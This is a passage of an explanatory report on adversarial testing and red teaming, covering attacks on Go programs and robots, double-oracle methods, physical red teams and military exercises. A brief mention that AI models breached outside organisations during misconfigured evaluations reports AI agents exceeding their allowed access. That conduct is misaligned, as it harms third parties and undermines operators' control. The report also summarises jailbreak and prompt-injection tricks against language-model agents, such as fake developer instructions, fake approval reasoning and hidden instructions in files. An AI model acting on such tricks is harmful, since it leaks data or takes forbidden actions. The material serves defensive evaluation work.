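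Training the opponent took only 20 million simulation steps, less than 3 percent of the number used to train the runner, or about eight hours on four processor cores. The attack worked less well in sumo wrestling, where a player who falls loses at once. There the opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, which reliably beat one of three humanoid wrestlers but did worse than ordinary opponents against the other two. The attack did worse still against four-legged robots. The researchers suspect that an opponent with fewer joints has fewer ways to confuse its victim, though they compared only two body types.

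Retraining the runner against the new opponent cut that opponent's win rate from 87 to about 10 percent. The researchers then repeated the attack on the retrained runner and found another opponent that won at least as often as the first, this time by lying in the runner's path and tripping it. Retraining also made the runner worse against the original blocker. A runner retrained only against the attack could no longer handle that blocker, and even one retrained against both lost to it 57 percent of the time, up from 48 percent before retraining. Developers should therefore rerun the ordinary tests after this kind of retraining.

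### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The humanoid robots were not very good at their games, so their weaknesses might have come from poor training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The opponent they trained could submit any position to KataGo's neural network and see its output, but could not read the network's internal values. When looking ahead, the opponent used that network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, because it would have learned little from losing every game.

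The first opponent took 0.13 percent as much computing to train as KataGo, and beat it 99.9 percent of the time when KataGo did not look ahead. It won on something of a technicality: it got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. When the researchers prohibited early passing, this opponent lost all 1,000 games.

They ran the training again on the repaired program and found a more serious weakness. The new opponent coaxes KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game and often notices the danger only one move before the capture. The results depend on how many positions KataGo examines before each move:

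| Positions examined per move | Early passing | Opponent's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Prohibited | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | Prohibited | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | Allowed | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | Allowed | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | Allowed | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. At 10 million positions, each move takes over an hour on a good home computer. If the players take turns playing black, no strategy can guarantee a win rate above 50 percent, so the 97.3 percent result means KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points.

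The opponent that beats KataGo loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat, so the three cannot be ranked by strength.

People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online without software help. The trained opponent won only 6.1 and 3.5 percent of its games against two other superhuman programs when it faced them without further training. Human players, however, have since used the same trick to beat several programs. Attackers could therefore develop an attack on a system they can copy and adapt it to one they can't.

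### Do the repairs hold?

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and by May 2023 the original opponent won hardly any games. Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further against the repaired program, and it then won 47 percent of its games with KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three repairs. They attacked newer KataGo versions that had practised on many more known traps. They also ran nine rounds of attack and repair, training KataGo against each new opponent. Finally they replaced the type of neural network with a transformer, in case the old type was to blame. New opponents found a way through every time:

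| Repair | New opponent's method | Positions examined per move | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on known traps, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | Inducing KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on known traps, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring around a small group | 65,536 | 42% |
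| The same program | Long ring with many exposed stones | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | Ring around small groups on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the research group's own summary, reports that the 65 percent in the first row falls to 27 percent when KataGo examines 65,536 positions. The 81 percent in the fifth row falls to 4 percent at 4,096 positions. But the attack in the fifth row used less than 5 percent of the computing that went into the repaired program, and the attack in the fourth row used 26 percent.

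After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all nine opponents it had trained against but still lost to new ones. A developer who reported "nine of nine known attacks defeated" would have been correct but misleading. In an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer says that the attacks in the last two rows exploit the same weakness as the original ring. By that reasoning, the six rows contain only two weaknesses. KataGo learned to avoid particular rings, although a human beginner can learn to avoid all of them from one explanation.

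Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing and that finding new attacks is the bottleneck. In their nine rounds, searching for attacks took 18 times as much computing as the repairs. They think training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work, but nobody knows how much variety that would require.

Newer studies have given the opponent other positions and goals. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker belongs to neither side. The paper also criticises earlier attacks on teams of cooperating agents, in which the attacker takes over one member. Even a member that acted at random sharply increased the team's failures, so such an attack must do more damage than random actions to show that its strategy helps. The opponent in *Verification of the Implicit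 World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) plays a board game but doesn't try to win. It chooses the legal moves most likely to make a generative model reply with an illegal one.

### Double oracle and its learned form

A developer who repairs one attack at a time can end up repeating the same fixes. In the patrol game, the robot patrols north, so the intruder learns to cross in the south. The robot then moves south, the intruder goes back north, and the robot follows. This cycle can continue forever without the guarantee rising above 0.40.

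The double-oracle method avoids the circle by keeping every strategy it has found. *Adversarial Structured Prediction for Multivariate Measures* (2017) credits the method to McMahan and colleagues and describes how it works. Each player starts with a short list of strategies. The algorithm works out the best mix for each player using only these lists. It then searches all possible strategies for each player's best response to the other's mix, adds any improvement to the lists, and repeats until it finds none. An "oracle" here is a procedure that returns a best response, not the test oracle that decides whether a robot has passed.

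With one strategy each at the start, the patrol game takes three rounds:

| Round | Robot's list | Intruder's list | Robot's guarantee on these lists | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | North | 0.90 | Intruder: south |
| 2 | North | North, south | 0.20 | Robot: south |
| 3 | North, south | North, south | 0.58 | None |

The last round reaches the 36 percent plan worked out earlier, and neither side can improve on it.

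In a game this small, the loop lists everything, so it saves no work. It becomes useful when the full table is too large to write down. The 2017 paper uses it for a language task with 40 word pairs, whose table would have about 1.3 × 10³¹ entries. The loop can also be very slow. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) constructs games in which each player needs only two strategies, but the loop may take 2ᵏ⁻¹ rounds to find them, where k grows with the size of the game. For k = 21 that is more than a million rounds. This slowdown requires the algorithm to break ties in the worst possible way, so typical games may be much quicker.

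A real robot and a real intruder have too many strategies to search exhaustively, and their detection rates aren't known in advance. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced policy-space response oracles, which replace exact calculation with learning and simulation. Each strategy is a neural network. Reinforcement learning trains an approximate best response to the other player's current mix of strategies, and simulation measures how each new network performs against all the old ones.

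Suppose the depot's owner continues the patrol game with a simulator that includes noises at the west gate. In round four, the simulated intruder discovers the trick of having an accomplice rattle the gate, and the guarantee falls from 0.58 to 0.10. Further training might then produce a robot that waits in the middle of the yard, ignores noises, and detects half of all intruders, whatever they do. This raises the guarantee to 0.50. Mixing in the old patrols would only lower it, because they fail against the accomplice. The owner accepts a detection rate eight percentage points lower against ordinary crossings so that the trick no longer helps intruders.

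If the intruder's training had missed the gate, the loop would have stopped at 0.58 and reported that neither side could improve. The guarantee therefore covers only strategies that the training can find and the simulator can represent. The number of simulations also grows quickly. Ten strategies on each side make 100 pairings to simulate, and one more on each side adds another 21. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce the amount of simulation. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to write the strategies as program code, which an engineer can read. At the depot, a line of code such as "wait until the robot turns at the north gate" would be easier to act on than a neural network. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey, cites related work on air combat between drones and on testing language models.

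DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in the computer game StarCraft II in 2019, using three kinds of agent. Main agents learned to play well against everyone. "Main exploiters" trained only to beat the current main agents, and "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses common to the whole group. DeepMind kept frozen copies of all of them as opponents, so the main agents had to keep beating old strategies while they learned to counter new ones. An exploiter can be a poor player in general, like the program that beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with such a population may produce more robust programs than self-play but would take more computation. They didn't test this on Go.

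### Many attacks instead of one

A search for the best response usually finds a single attack, so an owner who fixes that weakness still knows nothing about the next one. Quality-diversity search looks for many different attacks at once. In a common version, MAP-Elites, testers divide the possible attacks into cells, and the algorithm keeps the best attack it finds in each.

For the depot, four fence sectors and three postures (walking, crouching, crawling) would make 12 cells. The algorithm takes a stored attack, changes it slightly, simulates it, and determines which cell the result belongs to. If the robot detects the new attack less often than the one already stored there, the new attack replaces it. The owner gets up to 12 attacks and can see whether the robot is weak everywhere in the east or only against people who crawl.

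*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) applies this to teams of agents in a football simulator. The method, MADRID, needs no access to the system's internals and works with any type of agent. It is also much faster than training a best response because it trains nothing, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that includes the work. MADRID searches for game situations that a team handles badly, not for an opponent who reacts to the team, so it is closer to the worst-case search used in driving. A tester could use the situations it finds as starting points for training an opponent.

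*Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) combines quality-diversity search with language models that write new strategies for both sides. One of its tests is Gandalf, a puzzle in which the attacker tries to get a password out of a guarded language model. Together, the attackers beat the first six levels. The researchers then generated new defences, rejecting any that could no longer answer harmless questions, and within ten rounds none of the tested attackers could get the password. The paper suggests that defence may be easier than attack in this puzzle. But the attackers came from the earlier stage and could not adapt to the new defences. Like KataGo's wins over its old opponents, this result does not show how well the defence would hold up against new attackers.

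### Attacks designed for a known defence

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), who studied image classifiers, define an adaptive attack in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* as one that the attacker builds after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the developers later change the defence, they need a new attack to test it.

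They also recommend choosing the best attack for each case rather than the one that is best on average. Suppose the robot detects people who crawl 30 percent of the time on grass and 90 percent on gravel, and people who run 90 percent of the time on grass and 30 percent on gravel. On equal amounts of grass and gravel, a thief who always crawls or always runs is detected 60 percent of the time on average. A thief who crawls on grass and runs on gravel is detected only 30 percent of the time.

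*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) argues that an attack designed for a particular defence should almost always do much better than one that ignores it. If both do equally well, the tailored attack is probably poorly designed, and the defence may be no stronger than before.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that developers of language models have repeated many of the old mistakes. They examined 12 published defences against attacks that get a model to produce harmful content or that hide instructions in material it reads. Most of the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates, usually after testing with a fixed collection of old attacks or a general-purpose algorithm. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence, using an algorithm that proposed attacks, scored the results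 and used the scores to propose better ones. Against most of the defences, more than 90 percent of the attacks succeeded. For one defence, the attack success rate rose from 2 to 96 percent on the same set of tasks. For another, it was 76 percent when the search used no information about how the defence worked, and 95 percent when it did.

The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of tasks and defences, the search algorithm succeeded in 69 percent of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The algorithm therefore missed weaknesses that people could find. The result doesn't show that a typical person beats the algorithm, because it compares one algorithm with the combined efforts of a crowd.

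Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and their figures don't show how much effort a real attacker would need. They also warn against using the figures to rank the defences, because each was tested on different tasks. They checked every successful attack by hand, since an attack can also fool an automatic judge. The depot's owner should check the simulated intruder's successes the same way, in case it has learned to use a gap that exists in the software but not in the real fence.

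In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google argues that tests with fixed attacks provide only a baseline, and it tests its defences with attacks adapted to them. *AutoDojo* (2026) automates this process by repeating the search for attacks against each defence. The two defences that held up best restricted where an AI agent may get the inputs for its actions, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. Similarly, a warehouse lock that only a guard can open helps even when a security robot misses a thief. *AutoDojo* gives no confidence intervals, so small differences between defences mean little, but one successful attack is enough to show that an attacker can get through.

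### From the simulator to the yard

Training an intruder against a physical robot would take far too long. If a simulated intruder needs 50,000 attempts and a real attempt takes ten minutes, the physical training would take almost a year of nonstop attempts. The owner has to train the intruder in simulation and use the real robot only to check the results.

Even software can be too slow to train against. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes SearchBot, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy by looking ahead before every move. Training an opponent against it would have taken too much computation, so the researchers trained a fast neural network to imitate SearchBot and attacked the imitation. They believe the imitation is almost certainly easier to exploit than the original, so an attack that works on it still has to be tested on the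 real system. The depot's owner could train an imitation of the robot on patrol logs, but with about twelve intrusions a year, the logs would provide little basis for predicting how the robot reacts to someone who crawls.

The simulator's errors are another obstacle, because a learned intruder, like any worst-case search, tends to exploit them. The track tests by Fremont and colleagues used fixed scenarios with a single pedestrian, so they don't show how well a learned attack would transfer from simulation to the real world. The Go and humanoid robot experiments don't show this either, because the rules of Go are the same on every computer and the humanoids were tested only in simulation. But the Go expert's success suggests that if an attack is simple enough to explain, a hired climber can learn it and adjust it to the real yard, which the simulated intruder can't do.

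A learned attacker can also be too weak. *Keep on Going* (2025), a study of training humanoid robots to move robustly, notes that an attacker whose reward is the opposite of the robot's may stop improving. The robot then becomes good at resisting a weak attacker. The study's method instead gives the attacker a separate reward for causing safety failures. At the depot, a long run of detected intruders late in training could mean that the robot has improved or that the intruder has stopped learning. The owner can find out which by training a new intruder from scratch.

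Testers must also keep automated attackers away from real targets. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

### Replacing scripts in military simulations

Many military simulations still use scripted opponents. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *IFPV* that testing a plan against such an opponent can become one-sided target practice. They replaced the script with a language model trained on data from their own simulator. The model predicts where aircraft will go, giving extra weight to the most important bombers, and moves and fires its air defences accordingly. They report that the new opponent raised the average share of failed plans by 31.8 percent compared with a traditional rule-based one.

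The detailed results are less clear. In the easy setting, the weakest plans in the study succeeded 6.67 percent of the time against the simplest opponent and 4.00 percent against the new one. If each figure comes from 75 runs, which would fit the numbers, the difference is only two successes and could easily be chance. A general-purpose language model was a much weaker opponent, and the same plans succeeded against it 67 percent of the time. But all its averages are multiples of one third, which suggests only three runs per setting. The simulator is also two-dimensional, although the researchers call their testing "high-fidelity".

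The new opponent reacts to events, which a script may not do, but it is not trained to find the best response to the plan. At each step it takes the action to which its model assigns the highest probability, which may not be the most damaging one. Because the plan never changes during a run, it is an ideal fixed target for training. A reinforcement learning opponent trained against each plan would be a harder test than one that imitates earlier simulations.

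## What do human red teams add?

A human red team can try things that nobody put into the simulator. The simulated intruder at the hypothetical depot can only walk, crouch and crawl, because those are the movements someone programmed. It will never learn to cross the yard under a cardboard box, however long it trains. People are slower than software and each of their attempts costs more, but they already know many ways to avoid being noticed.

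### Eight Marines against a detector

Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* describes a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which Marines somersaulted past a person-detecting system. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, the detector was meant to warn an infantry squad of people approaching. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to supply training data. On the seventh day they played a game in which any Marine who touched the robot undetected would win. The detector missed all eight who tried.

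Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Scharre how Marines fooled an automated detection system. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly the whole time, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Scharre, quoted in Business Insider, explained that the system had learned to detect people walking, and that a human would easily have seen through such simple tricks.

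The game had a clear rule for winning, and the players could choose their own method. After six days in front of the sensor, the Marines could also guess what it had learned, an advantage a thief would lack.

The trial is weak evidence about detectors. The story comes from one official's recollection, and the press accounts give no date. DARPA (2018) names Root as manager of Squad X, the programme behind the detector. The accounts also give no detection rate for Marines who walked up normally that day, so the detector may have been poor at recognising anyone. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the results don't indicate what AI could do in 2023, and detectors have had three more years to improve since. But the trial does show that a red team may need little time or equipment, since the Marines had only one day, a box and a tree.

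### Setting up the test

Before a red team starts, the owner should write down its objective, the rules, what it knows and can reach, how much time it has, and what everyone will record. For the ordinary thief at the depot, the instructions might look like this:

| Item | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Objective | Reach the warehouse before the guardroom receives a correct alarm |
| Rules | No damage, no threats to staff, and a stop word that ends the attempt at once |
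| Knowledge | Three weeks of watching the patrols, but no software |
| Access | The public road outside the fence |
| Time | Ten nights |
| Recording | Separate cameras, and a log of every attempt, including abandoned ones |

The log should include abandoned attempts because, in the threat model, this thief gives up if the robot turns towards him. He then triggers no alarm and steals nothing, so a list of alarms and break-ins would leave him out.

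Some rules make the test less realistic. A thief might jam the robot's radio link, but jammers are illegal in many countries, so the testers may have to disconnect the antenna instead. This shows what happens once the link is down but not whether a thief could bring it down.

If the guard knows which night the team is coming, he will watch more closely than usual. The owner can tell him only that tests will take place sometime in the next few months, and have a manager on site who knows the details and can stop anyone from calling the police.

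American military cyber testers distinguish two kinds of assessment. In a cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, they try to find as many weaknesses as possible, and the people who run the system help by giving them documents, network diagrams and accounts. In an adversarial assessment, a team imitates a realistic attacker while the system's crew does its normal work. The testers measure how the attack affects the mission, and whether the crew notices it and recovers.

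In a cooperative assessment at the depot, the developer could watch the detector's confidence on a screen while somebody walks through the yard in one disguise after another. If the confidence drops to zero for a person under a box, the team has found a weakness but doesn't know whether a thief could use it. An adversarial assessment tests whether he could cross the yard under the box without the guard seeing him from the window.

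The cooperative assessment should come first, with time for repairs before the adversarial one. Otherwise, the team may spend its ten nights on weaknesses it could have found with the developer in an afternoon.

### The Pentagon's guidebook

In its September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense describes adversarial testing as using "simulated adversary forces and AI" to find vulnerabilities and assess their consequences. It recommends that testers repeat the attacks in cycles, use different routes, adapt the attacks as they learn more about the system, and check that each layer of defence works. The depot's layers are the robot's camera, the radio link, the guard and the warehouse lock.

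The Department expects red-team testing to make systems more resilient, show early which upgrades they need, and reveal tactics an enemy is likely to use. It also suits components whose inner workings nobody can inspect, such as the neural network in the depot robot's detector.

Besides the risk of wrong assumptions about the adversary, the Department notes that adversarial testing needs people and infrastructure, and that repeated attacks wear out equipment, so testers may need extra systems. The guidebook doesn't quantify these demands, but the testing time for the depot is easy to estimate. Running 59 final trials in each of the threat table's 108 cells would mean 6,372 trials. At ten minutes each, they would take about 133 eight-hour nights, not counting the search for the best approach or the wait for fog.

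The guidebook's section on adversarial testing doesn't specify how large a red team should be, how long it should work or when it can stop. It refers readers to a 2018 paper by Tuncali and colleagues on generating simulation tests for automated cars, which doesn't help someone managing a human red team.

The guidebook's next section, on systems the military has already accepted, refers to red teams by name. These dedicated teams try to exploit weaknesses or cause failures in the fielded system. The Department's reason is that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and many of the most serious failures are very rare. A red team at that stage also faces the real crew and its habits, although the test may disrupt normal operations. But an owner who waits until then may already have bought a robot that can be defeated with a cardboard box. A short red-team test before the purchase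 and a longer one afterwards would be better.

### A competition with 1.8 million attacks

Thousands of people can attack software at the same time, far more than can climb one fence. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants attacked AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as databases and payment systems. The company Gray Swan hosted the competition on its online platform, and the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it.

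The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, a goal for the attacker and criteria for success. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and the attacker had to obtain another patient's data. In another, the attacker had to make a sales agent sell at least 1,250 vials of insulin at ten times the legal maximum price. New scenarios appeared each week. The participants did not know which of 22 language models they were attacking, but they could word their attacks however they liked, see at once how the agent responded and try again.

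Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. That is 3.4 percent of all attempts, but the organisers calculate success rates per session, and a session can contain several attempts. By that measure, the rate was 12.7 percent. It depended heavily on whether the attacker addressed the agent directly or hid instructions in material that the agent read, such as a log file:

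| What the attacker made the agent do | Direct attacks | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Leak confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Pursue a goal that conflicts with its rules | 7.0% | not reported |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

A red team that only talked to the agents would have found them almost five times as secure as a team that hid its instructions would have. Every model also failed repeatedly on every kind of behaviour the organisers tested.

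The count of 62,000 may be somewhat too high. An AI system judged each attempt first, and human experts reviewed its decision if the participant appealed. Participants had reason to appeal only when the AI wrongly rejected an attack, so attacks it wrongly accepted may have stayed in the count. The organisers later used a stricter automatic judge to select attacks for a benchmark.

The number of successes is also a poor measure of how many different ideas people had. Many attacks were variations on a few tricks, such as fake instructions from the developer, fake reasoning that made the request look already approved, or a claim that a new session had begun. One template, in which the attacker only had to fill in the harmful request, worked on 58 percent of the behaviours tested with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The $171,800 in prizes partly rewarded quantity, which gave participants a reason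 to reuse a trick that worked. Other prizes went to whoever was fastest or broke a model first.

All these models are several generations old, so the percentages do not describe current agents. The design of the competition is still useful, and so are its attacks, which the organisers turned into a repeatable test. They selected 4,700 successful attacks, up to five for each pairing of behaviour and model, and replayed them against 19 models. With one attack per behaviour, models broke the rules in 20 to 60 percent of behaviours. With ten, the figure approached 100 percent for most models. High rates are unsurprising for models that people had already beaten, but the attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the competition.

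### Exercises with drones

Physical exercises are closer to the depot's problem, but their organisers publish much less about the results. The most relevant is VAPOR 26.1, which the US Air Force held in Florida from 22 March to 2 April 2026 to test whether camouflage, decoys and similar measures could hide valuable equipment from drones. DVIDS's *Kansas, North Dakota Battle Labs Evaluate Passive Defense Against sUAS*, an account by a military press officer, describes more than 300 flights. A "Red Air" team imitated three kinds of opponent: hobbyists, "informed" users and states. This is the same idea as the depot's teenager, thief and gang. The account calls the exercise a success but does not give how often each opponent found its target, so it can't show whether camouflage that fools a hobbyist also fools a state.

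Project Flytrap 5.0 began in Lithuania on 30 April 2026. American and British soldiers tested more than 50 technologies, including radars and interceptors, against a live opposing force, according to *Defeating the Swarm* (2026), published by the Department of War (the Pentagon). Major Jared Whitaker, the project's technical assessment lead, said that "in some ways failure is still success", because manufacturers get immediate feedback and can quickly change their equipment. This is a good way to improve a product, but it complicates any score, because if a manufacturer changes a radar between tests, the earlier results apply to a different system.

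Flytrap was the first exercise to use common test standards from the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, according to the Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force Enables Standardized Counter-UAS Assessment* (2026). A separate team collected data with instruments, and the evaluators combined the data with the soldiers' opinions.

The same standards applied at Falcon Peak 26.2, which ended in Arizona in late September 2026. Vincent (2026), in *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*, reports that at least 20 companies took part in three categories: drones that intercept other drones, shotgun-based weapons, and sensors. There were between 15 and 30 opportunities to intercept a drone. If each company had that many, a perfect record would show with 95 percent confidence only that its system misses fewer than about 10 percent of such drones after 30 attempts,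 or 18 percent after 15.

*How AI agents are informing JIATF-401’s procurement plans after Falcon Peak* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the task force plans to use these tests to decide what equipment to buy, and to share the results with the armed services and other federal agencies. No scores from any of the three exercises appear to be public. Keeping them secret is reasonable, since a list of the drones that each system missed would help smugglers. But the number of attempts, the opponent's instructions and the version of each system would reveal much less, and outsiders need them to judge how demanding an exercise was.

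### People compared with software

Few studies have people and software attack the same target. The best comparison so far is the contest by Nasr and colleagues, described earlier, in which a crowd of participants outdid a search algorithm. That result doesn't show how a red team of three or four people would do.

Both people and programs can find new attacks. The Marines thought of the box, while a program found the ring trick in Go, which people then copied. The setting probably explains the difference. Every legal move in Go exists in the software, so a program can try moves that an expert would dismiss. A depot contains many objects and habits that no simulator includes, and people are more likely to exploit those.

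Human attacks can be cheap if many people want to take part. The competition paid less than three dollars in prизes per successful attack, excluding staff and computing costs. The depot can't have 2,000 people test its fence, but a small team making ten-minute attempts over ten nights would get 480 tries. That is about one percent of the 50,000 that the simulated intruder needed, but people can manage with far fewer because they don't start by moving at random.

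Automated search is easier to repeat than human red teaming. A program can rerun an attack from the same starting point, while people learn between attempts and get tired, so the tenth night differs from the first. The owner can partly solve this by recording what the team did and hiring a climber to repeat it after every software update. Like the competition's 4,700 attacks, this replay only tests for attacks that are already known.

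Software can also test more variations than a red team can. Once a person has thought of the box, an engineer can add it to the simulator and vary its size, speed and route across the yard in thousands of combinations. The red team can then try the most successful versions in the real yard. Using both methods seems better than choosing one, because a person has to think of the box first, and the team doesn't have enough nights to find out under which conditions it stops working.

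In the competition, attacks that beat the most resistant models tended to work on the others too. Nobody has shown that the same holds for robots, but if it does, an owner of several robot models could save expensive human time by having the red team attack the most resistant one and then replaying the team's successful attacks on the rest.

### Using the threat table without confining the team

Red teams that choose their own targets may keep attacking where they expect to win and leave most of the threat table untested. The owner can prevent this by assigning them cells of the table for part of the time. At the depot, for example, the owner might assign cells on seven of the ten nights and let the team choose on the other three.

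On an assigned night, the team learns which intruder to play and what he has, but decides for itself how to get in. It can't control the weather, so it receives a list of open cells and picks one that matches the night's conditions. The list should start with cells where a break-in would do the most damage and cells where the simulator is least reliable. For example, if the simulated fog looks unrealistic, human testing is most needed in the foggy cells.

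On the free nights, the team can play any intruder and try anything the safety rules allow. Suppose the team gets in by hiding under a box. Any intruder can carry a box, so no cell counts as covered until somebody has tested it with one. If the owner had covered 40 of the 108 cells, coverage falls from 37 percent to zero. A manager with a coverage target would dislike this drop, so bonuses should not depend on the percentage.

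The split of seven and three is a guess that the owner can adjust. If the free nights keep producing more new weaknesses than the assigned nights, the team should get more free nights. An owner with two teams can also show the table to only one, because it lists what the owner has already thought of, and people who have read it may find it harder to think of anything else.

### Would another team have found more?

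The usual criticism of red teams is that their results depend on who attacks. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) shows how large the differences can be, using data from a ten-day contest in September 2025 in which people attacked AI systems in 11 tasks. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 were active. About 98 percent of the active participants solved the introductory task, but only about 34 percent solved the last one.

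If an owner had hired one of the active players at random to attack the last system, there would have been about a two in three chance of getting somebody who did not break it in the contest. A favourable report from that person would have meant very little. The chance that at least one of k randomly chosen players had solved the task is

1 − (1 − 0.34)ᵏ

If each player independently has a 34 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 71 percent for three players and 96 percent for eight. Some players may have stopped before the last task, so the 34 percent may reflect persistence as well as skill. Eight colleagues would add less than eight strangers, because colleagues probably know the same tricks.

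If several teams work separately, comparing their findings can also give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses they have all missed. Suppose the first team at the depot finds six weaknesses and the second finds five, including three that the first also found. The second team found half of the first team's six, so if it also found half of all the weaknesses, there are about ten in total. The two teams have found eight between them, so about two remain. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. For red teams the estimate is usually too low, because both teams tend to find the easy weaknesses, and it is imprecise with numbers this small.

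The owner can test a team's skill by leaving a known weakness in place. On one night, the robot could run last year's software, which misses people who crawl on grass. If the team doesn't find that weakness, its failure to find anything on the other nights is less reassuring.

Incentives can be as important as skill. A team paid by the robot's manufacturer may hold back findings so that it is hired again, and a team that earns a fee for every weakness may report several versions of the same one. The owner should choose the team and could pay a fixed fee plus a bonus for each new method of getting in. The Marines apparently needed no payment, but unpaid testers lose interest after a few nights.

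A log of hours, people, equipment and failed attempts shows the remaining differences. Without one, "no successful intrusion" could describe one evening's work by two students or three months' work by former burglars. Even a careful log can mislead if the teams did not face the same system for the same time. In the competition, the organisers added OpenAI's o3 model late and warn that this may have inflated its measured failure rate. One likely reason is that participants had already practised on the other models for weeks.

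Publishing the rules lets others check whether the test was too easy for the robot. For example, if the depot's rules had prohibited carrying objects, no team could have used the box, and a reader could point this out. The owner can publish the rules and the teams' level of effort without publishing the successful attacks, and should withhold those until the robot can detect them.

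## What can adversarial test results support, and for how long?

A successful attack shows that a system has a weakness, at least in the version and conditions tested, but an unsuccessful attack shows only that one adversary, with certain knowledge and a certain amount of effort, did not find a way through. If a climber hidden under a cardboard box reaches the invented depot's warehouse without being reported, one night is enough to show a weakness. If ten nights pass without a break-in, the owner still has to judge how good the climbers were.

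Suppose the owner thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the robot has a serious weakness. A team that would find such a weakness 60 percent of the time looks for one and fails. The chance that the weakness exists is then

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29 percent

With a team that would find it only 10 percent of the time, the chance falls only to 47 percent.

### Why attack attempts don't give a failure rate

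The 299-test rule requires tests that are independent and representative of actual use, and attack attempts are neither. Suppose a team tries eight ideas sixty times each over ten nights and never gets in. Applied to these 480 attempts, the usual formula gives 95 percent confidence that the robot misses fewer than about 0.6 percent of intruders. But the result covers only those eight ideas, and a thief who tries a different one may get in every time.

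The attempts also depend on each other, because the team drops what failed and refines what nearly worked. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the same problem in automated searches for software bugs. The statistics are much simpler if tests are independent draws from one distribution, but search-based tools use earlier results to choose new inputs, so their chance of finding a vulnerability should rise as the search continues.

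The usual bound applies to a single fixed approach, as in the 59 new trials for each cell of the threat table, but not to any other approach.

### Measuring effort and counting discoveries

Testers can instead measure how much effort the first success takes, following Littlewood's effort-based approach to security. Suppose five teams separately attack the same version of the robot. Three succeed after 12, 20 and 31 hours, and two give up after 40 hours each. Averaging only the successful times gives 21 hours, which underestimates the robot's resistance because it ignores the teams that failed. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, a better estimate is the total effort divided by the number of successes, or 143/3, which is about 48 hours.

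That assumption is doubtful because teams learn, but the median does not depend on it. Two of the five teams had succeeded by hour 20 and three by hour 31, so the median is 31 hours. With only five teams this is a rough figure, and it applies only to thieves who start with the same knowledge, since anyone who has already heard about the trick needs far less time.

The owner can also plot a discovery curve, which shows how many different weaknesses a team has found as its effort grows. Suppose a team finds three weaknesses on the first night, two on the second, one each on the third, fourth and sixth, and none on the last four. The curve may have flattened because few weaknesses remain or because the team has run out of ideas. If a new team finds four more on its first night, the old team had run out of ideas.

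Near misses can be informative even when no attack succeeds. Baez and Diamond (2025), in *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory*, study searches for the largest difference in a program's behaviour between similar inputs. They use extreme value statistics to estimate the risk that a longer search would find a larger difference, and try this on real Java libraries that may leak information.

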